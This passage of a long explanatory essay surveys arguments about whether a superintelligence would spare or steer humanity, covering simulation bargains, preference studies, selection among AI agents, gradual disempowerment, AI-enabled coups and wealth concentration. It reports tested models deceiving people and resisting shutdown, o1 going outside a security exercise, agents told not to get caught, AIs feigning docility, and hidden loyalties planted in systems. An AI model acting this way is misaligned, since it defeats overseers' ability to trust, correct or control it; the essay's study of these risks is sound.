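Much also depends on what "slight" means. The same reader imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people. Earth's share of sunlight is worth less than a millionth of a point, so the AI would leave the gap that lets it through. But suppose there are 10²² stars within reach, and the delay from sparing people would lose the AI a billionth of them. That is 10¹³ stars, worth 10¹⁶ points,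 which is more than a million times what it would lose by killing everyone. An AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources for human survival would spare people in both cases. One that put a fixed value on each life might spare them in the second case only if it found a way to avoid the delay, perhaps by expanding from another planet first.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI's concern for humans would also have to be of the right kind. An AI might grant any wish within a small budget, and people would die out the first time someone wished for it. It might edit people to suit its own tastes, much as humans might remove agonising parasites from nature if they could. It might count every animal equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. In a follow-up interview for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky compared slight concern to a computer running Windows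 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require programmers to write all of it.

Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. If people tried to help weaker creatures and the creatures hated it, most people would try something else. An AI that cared slightly about what people wanted could ask them, and they would say they didn't want to die. Soares doubts that an AI would care in this sense, but after the exchange he gave more weight to the possibility that it would keep people alive and change them to suit itself. They disagree partly about whether caring what someone else wants is a simple motive that many minds would have or a peculiarity of human minds.

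People might also die for reasons that an AI's slight concern for them wouldn't outweigh. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25 per cent: 15 points from industrial expansion, 5 from the takeover itself and 4 from AIs that actively want to kill people (figures are rounded). Including cases where some people survive, he expects about half of humanity to die. Levin, who thinks people would fight back, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

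Even if the hopeful side is right, the superintelligence would spare people without serving their ends. They might be very comfortable with all of Earth's sunlight to use, but the superintelligence would still decide what they could do with it and whether they could ever leave Earth.

### Paying an AI from another world

Matolcsi argues that an AI with no concern for people might still spare them for a reward. He proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through space, humanity should run convincing simulations of societies about to build a superintelligence. When an unaligned AI takes over a simulated Earth, the simulators would give it ten real planets if it commits itself to leaving people alone, but at most a computer to run on if it harms them.

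An AI that took over the real Earth couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability it gives to being in one. If sparing people costs it one planet in the real world and would earn it ten in a simulation, it should spare them when:

10 × q > 1 − q

This is true whenever q is more than one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The AI would have to commit early, before it could tell a simulation from reality.

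Soares objects that humanity may have almost no chance of succeeding, which would leave nobody to run the simulations. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches. If survival from here takes 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the branches where people survive have about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight. Even if the survivors offered all 10²² stars, the offer would be worth about a quarter of a star. Matolcsi replies that the branches could be counted from 200 years ago, when many more futures were open. Soares also thinks the survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else, but Matolcsi says he would hand them over.

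The scheme therefore works only if some version of humanity solves alignment, at least a few people there keep a promise made for the benefit of strangers, and an AI takes the possibility seriously. Nobody should rely on it, but it would require almost nothing of people today.

### What current models reveal

Nobody can test a superintelligence, so the evidence about AI goals comes from weaker systems. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices were consistent. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking, and a model choosing at random would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The larger models were more consistent. Some of their rankings were also disturbing, such as those that placed lives in some countries above lives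 in others.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences models express can change with the wording and layout of the questions. Consistent answers may therefore partly result from asking the questions the same way each time. They also don't show that a model would act on its stated preferences in other tasks.

Behaviour is better evidence. Models have deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but Carlsmith thinks they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or trying to be helpful. He had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a truly alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast. Yudkowsky reports that when a security exercise was broken, OpenAI's model o1 got the answer by going outside the exercise. This fits Carlsmith's description, since the model was trying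 to finish its task. But Yudkowsky traces its persistence to training that rewarded it for solving hard problems, and he expects companies to keep making AI more persistent because that is profitable.

Carlsmith complains that some pessimists treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, titled their reply to the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI trained to be friendly to act friendly in situations like those in its training, so that behaviour isn't evidence against their view. Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should count for more, and Carlsmith thinks current models do fairly well there too.

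Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model has 10,000 chances to misuse its access and never does. If its true failure rate were above 0.03 per cent, a clean record would have less than a 5 per cent chance, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a widely used model might have a million such chances, and at 0.03 per cent it would fail about 300 times. That may be acceptable if people can notice each failure and repair the damage, but not if a single failure would let the system take permanent control.

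This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real situations and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. Developers can make tests more realistic, but they can't test a model by giving it a real chance to take over the world. Yudkowsky similarly points out that an easygoing friend who seems to have no wish to rule the universe has never been offered the chance.

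## Reasons it might not steer humanity at all

A superintelligence that had the chance to rule might still leave human heredity alone because it was obedient, indifferent or respectful of people's choices. It might also be unable to steer humanity if institutions adopted it slowly, societies were too unpredictable to direct, or rival systems obstructed one another, and nobody may build one in the first place. An objection can be strong against steering evolution but barely apply to reshaping an economy, where results arrive much sooner.

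| Objection | Kind | Against steering heredity | Against reshaping an economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | Capability | Decisive if true | Decisive if true |
| Institutions adopt it slowly | Capability | Weak | Moderate |
| Societies are unpredictable | Capability | Moderate | Weak |
| Rival systems compete | Capability | Strong | Weak |
| It only obeys | Motive | Weak | Weak |
| It is indifferent to people | Motive | Strong | Weak |
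| It respects human choice | Motive | Moderate | Weak |

### It may never exist, or may spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep under control, rather than something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, customers decide whether to use them, and organisations change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades.

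Past forecasts give some support for this. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls a technologist who, in 2017, pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. California still has a housing crisis in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that the word "intelligence" blurs capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A machine might know how to reform a health service but be unable to do it because nobody has given it money, staff or legal authority. The forum post *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* gives the example of Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate, whatever his skill at planning. This is a good reason to distinguish intelligence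 from power, but people can give a machine authority, and a company may feel it has to if it sees its rivals doing so.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including slow adoption, strict speed limits on progress and the dismissal of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) said the essay's thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. Ten months later, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might cause. He still thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

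Whether that discontinuity is near is uncertain. The researcher Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that current systems do not yet truly improve themselves. People still choose which part of the code the AI should work on, and AI is not good enough at judging its own results. Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80 per cent of their code, but they have to check it line by line. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists their August 2026 essay, which argues from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research. Investors are nevertheless funding attempts at self-improving AI. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. These investors evidently think it is possible, but investors have often been wrong about timing.

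A superintelligence can't steer humanity if nobody ever builds one. Slow adoption is a much weaker objection, at least for evolution. If institutions took 40 years to adopt a capable system, a plan to transform the economy within a decade would fail. But the mild fertility policy described earlier needs about 540 years to move a trait by one standard deviation, so a 40-year delay would lengthen the programme by only 7 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to predict that far ahead. They describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and say they don't know what comes after it.

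Slow adoption does not restrain everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works, so a hostile system might do great damage quickly. Steering heredity is less like an attack because it needs clinics and parents to cooperate for generations.

### Societies may be too unpredictable

In a chaotic system, tiny disturbances grow until they change how the whole system behaves. *The Power of Intelligence* points out that uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make the movements of visible objects unpredictable surprisingly soon, which would limit what even a superintelligence could forecast. Human societies are probably no easier to predict, since people also react to forecasts about themselves.

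Imagine a planner whose errors double every year. It can measure the state of society to within a hundredth of the largest error it can tolerate. Its forecasts then remain useful for:

years = log₂(tolerable error / measurement error) = log₂(100) ≈ 6.6

A useful forecast 100 years ahead would require measurements about 10³⁰ times finer than the error allowed in the forecast. Nobody could measure a society that precisely, however intelligent they were.

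But the planner doesn't need a 100-year forecast. If it measures again and corrects every five years, the error grows 32-fold between corrections and reaches only about a third of what the planner can tolerate. A thermostat can similarly keep a room at 20 degrees all winter without predicting the weather in February.

A commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that no agent can control more than it can predict. This is true, but the prediction can be short-term and rough. A thermostat works only because heating warms the room. If child payments lowered the birth rate, a planner that believed they raised it would push the rate further from its target with every correction. The planner also needs strong enough tools, because a small heater can't warm a large hall however often someone adjusts it.

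Averages can also be easier to predict than single events, which helps a planner. *The Power of Intelligence* makes this point about fairly simple chaotic systems. A planner who wants a certain birth rate needs to know only roughly how many couples will have a child next March, not which ones.

It is much easier to correct an economy frequently than to correct heredity frequently. A central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year has 216 chances to change them in one 27-year generation. A planner trying to change heredity could count gene variants in newborns every year, but would often have to wait decades to see their effects in adults. Unpredictability is therefore mainly a reason not to try to change traits that appear late in life, or whose benefits depend on what the world is like decades later.

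### Competition may leave nobody in control

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that humans could lose control even if no single AI seized it. He expects many advanced systems instead of one, because armies, companies and private users want different things and several systems can work in parallel. These systems will differ, new ones will resemble old ones, and some will spread more than others. Those are the three conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks points out that they do not require sex, genes or even reproduction, because developers can copy, retrain or imitate what worked. Web browsers evolved this way. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built a successor on the same technology as the rival browser Chrome.

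Hendrycks thinks selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others. This need not involve bad intentions. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs, for example, leaves more cubs of his own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls an AI selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors, because this reduces human control.

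In one of Hendrycks's scenarios, most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. Agents given the second instruction have more options and tend to win. Supervisors check the agents' work carefully at first, but stop after months without finding a mistake. Companies then give the agents vaguer tasks, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Several generations of AI might fit into minutes, compared with decades for one human generation.

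Law-breaking agents could become common quickly. If they start as 1 per cent of all agents and spread 10 per cent faster than the others in each generation, they make up half after about 48 generations. With a new generation every month, that takes four years.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, resemble their parents, and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by seldom letting dogs that attack people breed. The three conditions don't determine which traits spread. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires selection to be blind, meaning that nobody with foresight chooses what gets to reproduce.

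So far, people have chosen how AI models change. Engineers make large, deliberate changes between models, rather than leaving GPT-4 to produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Companies also borrow improvements from one another, so the lines of descent mix. Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. They find it unclear how Darwinian AI development will be overall, but they argue that a process becomes less clearly Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it.

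A competitive market might still weaken the breeders' control. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power both became safer despite competition, because customers and regulators demanded it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

In the example above, the two sides disagree about one number. If developers find and remove a share d of the law-breaking agents in each generation, those agents lose ground when:

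1.1 × (1 − d) < 1

This is true when d is above about 9 per cent. If developers remove 20 per cent, the law-breakers decline by 12 per cent a generation relative to the others, even though each survivor still has an advantage.

Developers might fail to reach 9 per cent because they can't spot the law-breakers or because they don't want to. A company whose agent breaks the law unnoticed may profit while strangers bear the harm, whereas airline passengers care about safety because they are on the plane. The law-breakers are hard to spot because engineers don't fully understand how AI systems work inside. Boudry and Friederich compare this with plant breeding before modern genetics, when breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. They think people could still select against selfishness without fully understanding the systems, but admit that AI might be harder to make safe than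 aircraft.

An AI might also pretend to be docile until it was out of danger. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the AI is already selfish. Natural selection could make it selfish only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but they concede that an AI could still acquire hidden aims in some other way and cause a catastrophe.

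Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off if AIs "went feral", as escaped animals do when they start choosing their own mates. Feral AIs would copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing power over many generations. Boudry and Friederich also describe "Robotic Park", a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which people set up this kind of selection on purpose. Millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory, and the winners get to make more robots. Boudry (2025) writes in *The Selfish Machine* that working on their reply to Hendrycks made him take evolutionary dangers more seriously. It made Friederich less worried about them, though he still fears other disasters. Both suspect that very intelligent feral AIs would plan their own development instead of leaving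 it to blind selection.

Under competition, no one would be in charge of humanity's future. If Hendrycks is right, competition among AIs determines the outcome and nobody chooses it. If Boudry and Friederich are right, each owner controls its own AIs, but the owners share no plan for humanity. Competition is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a superintelligence would steer the whole species, and it supports Bostrom's claim that this would need a singleton. A single country might still steer its own population for a while. Hendrycks also allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition.

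The objection hardly applies to reshaping an economy, because competing companies already change where people work and what they buy without agreeing on a goal. Better AI would let companies do so faster.

### An obedient system waits for instructions

A perfectly obedient superintelligence would leave human heredity alone until somebody told it to act. It would have no motive of its own to steer humanity, but it would make it easier for people to act on theirs. People could simply tell it to keep their birth rate at 2.1, and it could supply the measurements and the model. Programmes run by people depend on officials who retire, lose elections or change their minds, but a machine could run the same programme for two centuries unless somebody with authority told it to stop.

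Obedience also doesn't make a system safe for people other than those it obeys. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could breed AIs to be as lethal as possible and keep full control of which ones it copied. Those AIs would be domesticated in the same sense as fighting dogs.

The likelihood of steering then depends on what the AI's owners want. Most companies have little reason to wait generations for a result. A company that demands a return of 10 per cent a year values a dollar earned in one year at about 91 cents, and a dollar earned in 27 years, about one human generation, at less than 8 cents. It would rather use its AI to win customers. It might sell embryo tests to parents, but it would profit whichever traits they chose, so it would not need to move the population in any particular direction.

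Governments and religious movements sometimes plan far into the future, and some have tried to control who has children, so the prospect of an obedient machine is little reassurance. Anyone trying to predict what it will do should study the people who give it orders.

### An indifferent system has better things to do

A superintelligence with no interest in people would have little reason to improve or spoil human heredity. People bred cattle for meat and milk, but they have never tried to breed most kinds of beetle, which they have no use for. Boudry adds that a very clever machine might have no aims at all and do nothing.

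Even a system that needed something from people would have faster ways to get it than changing how they evolve. It could change their opinions in a single conversation, as the persuasion experiments showed, and it could pay them for their work straight away. Even an edit given to every newborn would take decades to reach most of the population. If the system wanted obedient workers, it would do better to build robots than to breed people, because automated factories that doubled every two and a half years would multiply more than a thousandfold in one 27-year human generation.

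A superintelligence might still steer human evolution if it had goals about people themselves, such as a preference for a certain kind of human body or mind. It might also do so if it were so patient, and had so many resources, that a 500-year programme seemed a small effort. But most goals would not lead to such a programme, including most of the hostile or alien ones that sceptics fear.

Boudry and Friederich describe a trend that seems to suggest the opposite. As human intelligence has grown in influence, natural selection has weakened. Breeders control the reproduction of farm animals, and people use embryo selection and prenatal tests on themselves. They speculate that humans or AIs might one day free even wild animals from the cycle of high birth rates and early death, though they call the idea tentative. The trend suggests that a superintelligence could take over from natural selection,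 but people have mostly done so where they wanted something, such as healthier children or more milk.

Indifference is probably the best reason to doubt that a machine acting for its own ends would steer human evolution, but an indifferent machine could still change it unintentionally. Boudry and Friederich report that people and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals. Nobody planned this, but it has changed the conditions in which wild mammals live and breed. A machine that took over farmland for solar panels could likewise affect which people survived and had children.

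However, a superintelligence would have strong reason to reshape the economy, because land, energy and computer chips are useful for almost any long-term goal, and it could start acquiring them at once.

### A well-meaning system might hold back

A system that cared about people might leave decisions about their heredity to them, as parents do when they pay for a daughter's education and let her choose her own career. But a superintelligence might advise nearly everyone, so its influence could reach far more people than a parent's does.

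If ten thousand doctors advise couples about having children, and each leans independently, typically by about 10 per cent one way or the other, their leanings mostly cancel out and the average is only about 0.1 per cent. If a single AI advises every couple, there are no other advisers to offset its lean. Suppose ten million couples ask it about starting a family, and it emphasises the cost slightly more than it could have. If one couple in a hundred then has one child fewer, there will be 100,000 fewer children. Refusing to answer would also have effects, because the couples would turn to friends, advertisements or another AI.

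Such a system can't avoid influencing people, but it could do so without steering them. Like the video service described at the start, an adviser could affect births without changing its behaviour to push the birth rate up or down. It could consider what each couple wanted and ignore national totals. Researchers could test this by giving it false birth statistics. If its advice to couples changed when the reported rate fell, the adviser would be steering.

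Holding back from steering is harder for a system that can foresee the results. It might know that one way of describing parenthood would lead to 1.3 children per woman and another to 1.7, and whichever it used, it would be knowingly accepting that result. If it foresaw a fall to 0.5, at which each generation would be about a quarter the size of the one before, many people would think it wrong to say nothing. It could limit itself to intervening when the birth rate left a wide range, but that would still be a loose kind of steering. Or it could publish its forecast and let people choose a target, although their choice would depend partly on how it described the options.

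A superintelligence that chose not to steer humanity would also have to decide whether to stop others from doing so. If a government used a weaker AI to run a breeding programme and the superintelligence did nothing, it would leave the future to the least scrupulous. Stopping the programme would impose the superintelligence's own rule on that government, and enforcing the rule everywhere would require the power of a singleton. Even so, banning breeding programmes would leave people much freer than setting a target for their children's traits.

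A well-meaning system could plausibly refuse to steer heredity, because parents would go on having children without its help. Staying out of economic decisions would be much harder if machines did most of the work, because somebody would have to decide whether the next factory made medicines or yachts. The system could build whatever its customers ordered, but then the richest customers would have the most say.

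## Who would own and control the abundance

If automated factories make whatever customers order, each person's share of the abundance depends on how much money they have. Most people now get their money by working. In an economy that didn't need their work, they would have to live on what they owned or on what others gave them. Most people own little of the machinery, land and computing power that would produce the wealth.

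### Tenfold output and lower wages

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and workers receive 60 per cent of this as wages. American workers have received about that share for more than a century, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. AI then raises output tenfold, if bottlenecks allow it, but labour's share falls to 2 per cent:

total wages before = 60% × 100 = 60

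total wages after = 2% × 1,000 = 20

Total wages fall to a third of their former level, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 980. Average income rises tenfold, but someone who owns nothing and earns an average wage can buy only a third as much as before. Total wages would stay the same if labour received 6 per cent of the new output, and would more than triple at 20 per cent. Wages therefore fall only if labour's share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows.

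About two centuries ago, during the Industrial Revolution, the economist David Ricardo changed his mind and concluded that machines could make a country richer and its workers poorer. Paul Krugman explains in modern terms that Ricardo had realised technology can push wages down even as GDP rises, if it raises the demand for capital and lowers the demand for labour. Economists still debate whether this happened to British workers at the time, partly because the data are poor.

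### Would labour's share fall so far?

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), they point out that someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As hammers pile up, their owners earn less on each one, and people who can swing them earn more. This has limited how much inequality capital accumulation creates. But if robots can swing the hammers, extra hammers stay useful, and the owners of hammers and robots eventually receive almost all income.

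Ownership is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel think that full automation could push the coefficient for income to around 0.95. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

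A family home offers little protection, because it isn't used to make robots or computers. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a home's value comes from an ageing building or from being near other people.

Small differences in returns would also compound. If two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, one at 8 per cent a year and the other at 6 per cent, the first is about 6.5 times as rich as the second after 100 years. Today a clever founder with no inheritance can still overtake both. Trammell and Patel expect founders to lose that chance once AI does the work of entrepreneurs. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is importing equipment that makes their underused workers more productive.

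In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that labour's share of income could fall a long way, but argues that it would reach zero only if people had no advantage left in any task, or if capital kept growing without limit. Investors add machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year because newer models make it obsolete, and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine has to earn 33 per cent of its price every year, however many already exist. Once returns drop below that, the stock of machines stops growing, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

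The robot in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example would easily clear this hurdle at first, but nobody knows how far its earnings would fall as robots multiplied. If output rose tenfold and capital's share settled at 80 per cent, workers would be much better off than they are now. Albrecht's objection is therefore serious, but it does not guarantee that labour's share would stay above 6 per cent.

Ben Thompson makes a different objection in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He expects people to keep wanting things other people make, such as art, conversation and podcasts. He also points out that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only about 1 per cent two centuries later, and that the jobs that replaced farming paid far better. In the opening example, buyers would need to spend only 6 per cent of the new output on human work to keep total wages at their old level,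 which seems achievable. But the wages might be very uneven, because one podcaster can entertain millions of listeners while a redundant lorry driver may have no audience.

Thompson also asks whether owning robots would matter if every material desire were met. It would matter to anyone who couldn't pay for what the robots made. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Dos Capital*, generally favours free markets but thinks that people without capital would starve in this scenario unless somebody gave them something. He worries much less about inequality itself, and wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and nobody he loved grew old. But he does worry that great wealth turns into political power.

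### Would people remain the owners?

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Trammell and Patel take human ownership for granted. If AI systems could own property, the best investors among them might end up with nearly all of it. Even if they couldn't, they might ignore human claims to it. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

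Assadi is more hopeful. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he suggests giving AIs property rights. They might then leave human property alone even if people did no useful work, because seizing it could disrupt the capital markets that the AIs also relied on. Mowshowitz replies that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often had their property taken by others who continued to respect each other's property. Assadi's argument works only if an AI couldn't tell in advance whose property would be seized next. If every AI expected the seizures to stop at humans, markets among AIs could continue much as before.

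### When a strike no longer hurts

Workers can refuse to work, which gives them influence over employers and governments even where they have few legal rights. If wages reflect what workers add to output, a strike by a tenth of the workers in the opening example reduces output by about 6 per cent before automation, but by only 0.2 per cent afterwards.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare dependence on AI revenue to the resource curse. A government funded by oil has less reason to look after its citizens than one funded by taxes on their work. They expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to face the same incentive.

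Drago and Laine think AI will start replacing workers in large offices. In their 2030 example, an AI system does any junior employee's tasks faster and better for $10,000 a year. The company stops hiring juniors and later begins to dismiss them. As the systems improve, the cuts move up through the managers, until a few companies have no human staff. Drago and Laine admit that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow this down, and that jobs which depend on prestige or personal relationships would last longer.

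The comparison with oil has its limits. Norway has a lot of oil and a generous welfare state, so income from resources doesn't force a government to neglect its people. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needed its workers. Pensioners may be a better comparison, because they do little paid work but have considerable influence in elections. This suggests that votes can protect people who aren't needed for production, at least where politicians still have to win elections.

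Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, and that redistribution might even become easier because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. They suggest that ordinary people could keep some power through their ability to cause damage, if societies deliberately arranged for it. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get from physical work and now get at the gym. A safe version of this is hard to imagine, because an ability frightening enough to protect a million people from a robot army would also be available to the most reckless of them.

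Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful by developing AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep labour a bottleneck forever. Drago and Laine's own example partly supports Trammell and Patel, because in it the AI produces worse work when people stay involved. Tools that help workers would protect them only as long as a person with AI did better than AI alone. That delay might still be valuable, since workers could use it to win other protections while strikes were still effective.

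### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever rebelled, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Large institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people to run them. Even brutal regimes have needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, which set some limit on how badly they could treat everyone. Replacing those people with AI would weaken both kinds of influence.

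A customer can buy coffee because thousands of people find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and because her own job gives her money to pay them. If AI takes the jobs, less of the money reaches people, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that has people check every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Employers also pay social security contributions for human staff but not for software. Young people have less reason to train for jobs that machines may soon take.

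This could happen while people were getting richer. If their income doubled as the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of spending would fall from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. Like the slow-growing minds in Bostrom's argument, they would have more than before but hardly any influence over what came next. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

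AI could replace people as writers, artists and companions. People would then have less influence over which stories and beliefs spread. Many might spread because they kept people's attention or suited the companies that ran the systems.

A government that gets its revenue from AI profits needs its citizens' consent less. It might provide efficient services through AI officials and leave voters with little to decide. Economic and political changes could also reinforce each other. A company that replaces its staff can use the savings to lobby for looser rules and advertise the benefits of automation, and looser rules let it replace more people.

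This could happen even if every AI did what it was told. A bank's AI might approve loans as the bank wishes and a ministry's AI might cut costs as the minister wishes, yet their combined effects could still cause harm. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each system with its developers' intentions isn't enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this combined harm.

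Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide, such as protest movements, political conflict and people's dislike of being pushed around. He thinks the greatest upheaval might come from people's expectation of advanced AI, before the technology arrives.

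History supports Jedlička's view that people would be likely to resist. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but doubt that this would be enough, because the companies that gained from automation would also gain influence over voters and governments. The outcome may depend on when workers resist. They can win a great deal while a strike would cut output by 6 per cent, but by the time it would cut output by only 0.2 per cent, those in power may no longer need to listen. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the conflict would end well.

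Another objection is that people could ask their own AIs how to prevent it. Loyal and competent AIs would give good warnings. But the owner of a small firm may know that automation is weakening everyone's position and still automate, because the firm would otherwise go bankrupt. Countries face the same kind of race over weapons, so the warnings would help only if they led to an enforceable agreement.

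### A small group with obedient machines

A few people could also seize power quickly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally requires help from many people, such as soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan, but AI could replace them.

Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them reports it is about 0.6 per cent. If obedient machines reduce the number of plotters to five, that chance rises to 77 per cent.

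Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. The head of a state or company could deploy systems that are openly loyal to one person instead of to the law. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to make plans, design weapons and break into computers.

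Better alignment doesn't remove this danger and may make it worse, since an AI that faithfully obeys its owner would also obey an order to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse such orders, and want outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties. They also want several groups to have access to the most powerful systems, so that none has an overwhelming advantage. Sharing access conflicts with efforts to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists. A compromise would be to give access only to several institutions that watch one another, such as courts, legislatures and rival companies.

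### Ways to share the income

The sums needed to protect workers may be small compared with the new wealth. In the opening example, a tax of about 4 per cent on the owners' income would raise the 40 units workers need to get back to where they started. The hard part is getting the right people to agree to such a tax and to keep agreeing to it.

| Remedy | Who must consent | What could make it fail |
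|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | Legislatures, including those of countries to which capital could move | Owners invest elsewhere or save less |
| Tax on land and natural resources | One country's legislature | Rents may be too small a share of income |
| Public fund that pays dividends | A legislature, or owners who hand over shares | A government raids the fund, or the best companies stay private |
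| Universal payments | Taxpayers and every later government | Recipients have no leverage when a government cuts them |
| Windfall clause | A company's directors and shareholders | The company that gets rich never signed, or nobody can make it pay |

Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They recognise that investors can avoid it by moving their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If returns are 5 per cent a year and all new investment goes to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If returns are 100 per cent, this takes at most a year. A tax haven that grew this fast might also become too powerful for other countries to punish.

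Albrecht thinks the tax could hurt workers even if every country joined. If savers insist on earning 5 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax on capital income means a machine must earn 10 per cent before tax. Investors build fewer machines, and the workers who would have used them are less productive and earn less. This argument is strong while wages are most people's main income, but much weaker at the end of the opening example, where wages are only 20 units. If a tax halved them but paid for transfers of 50 units, workers would still be three times as well off as without it. The tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel concede.

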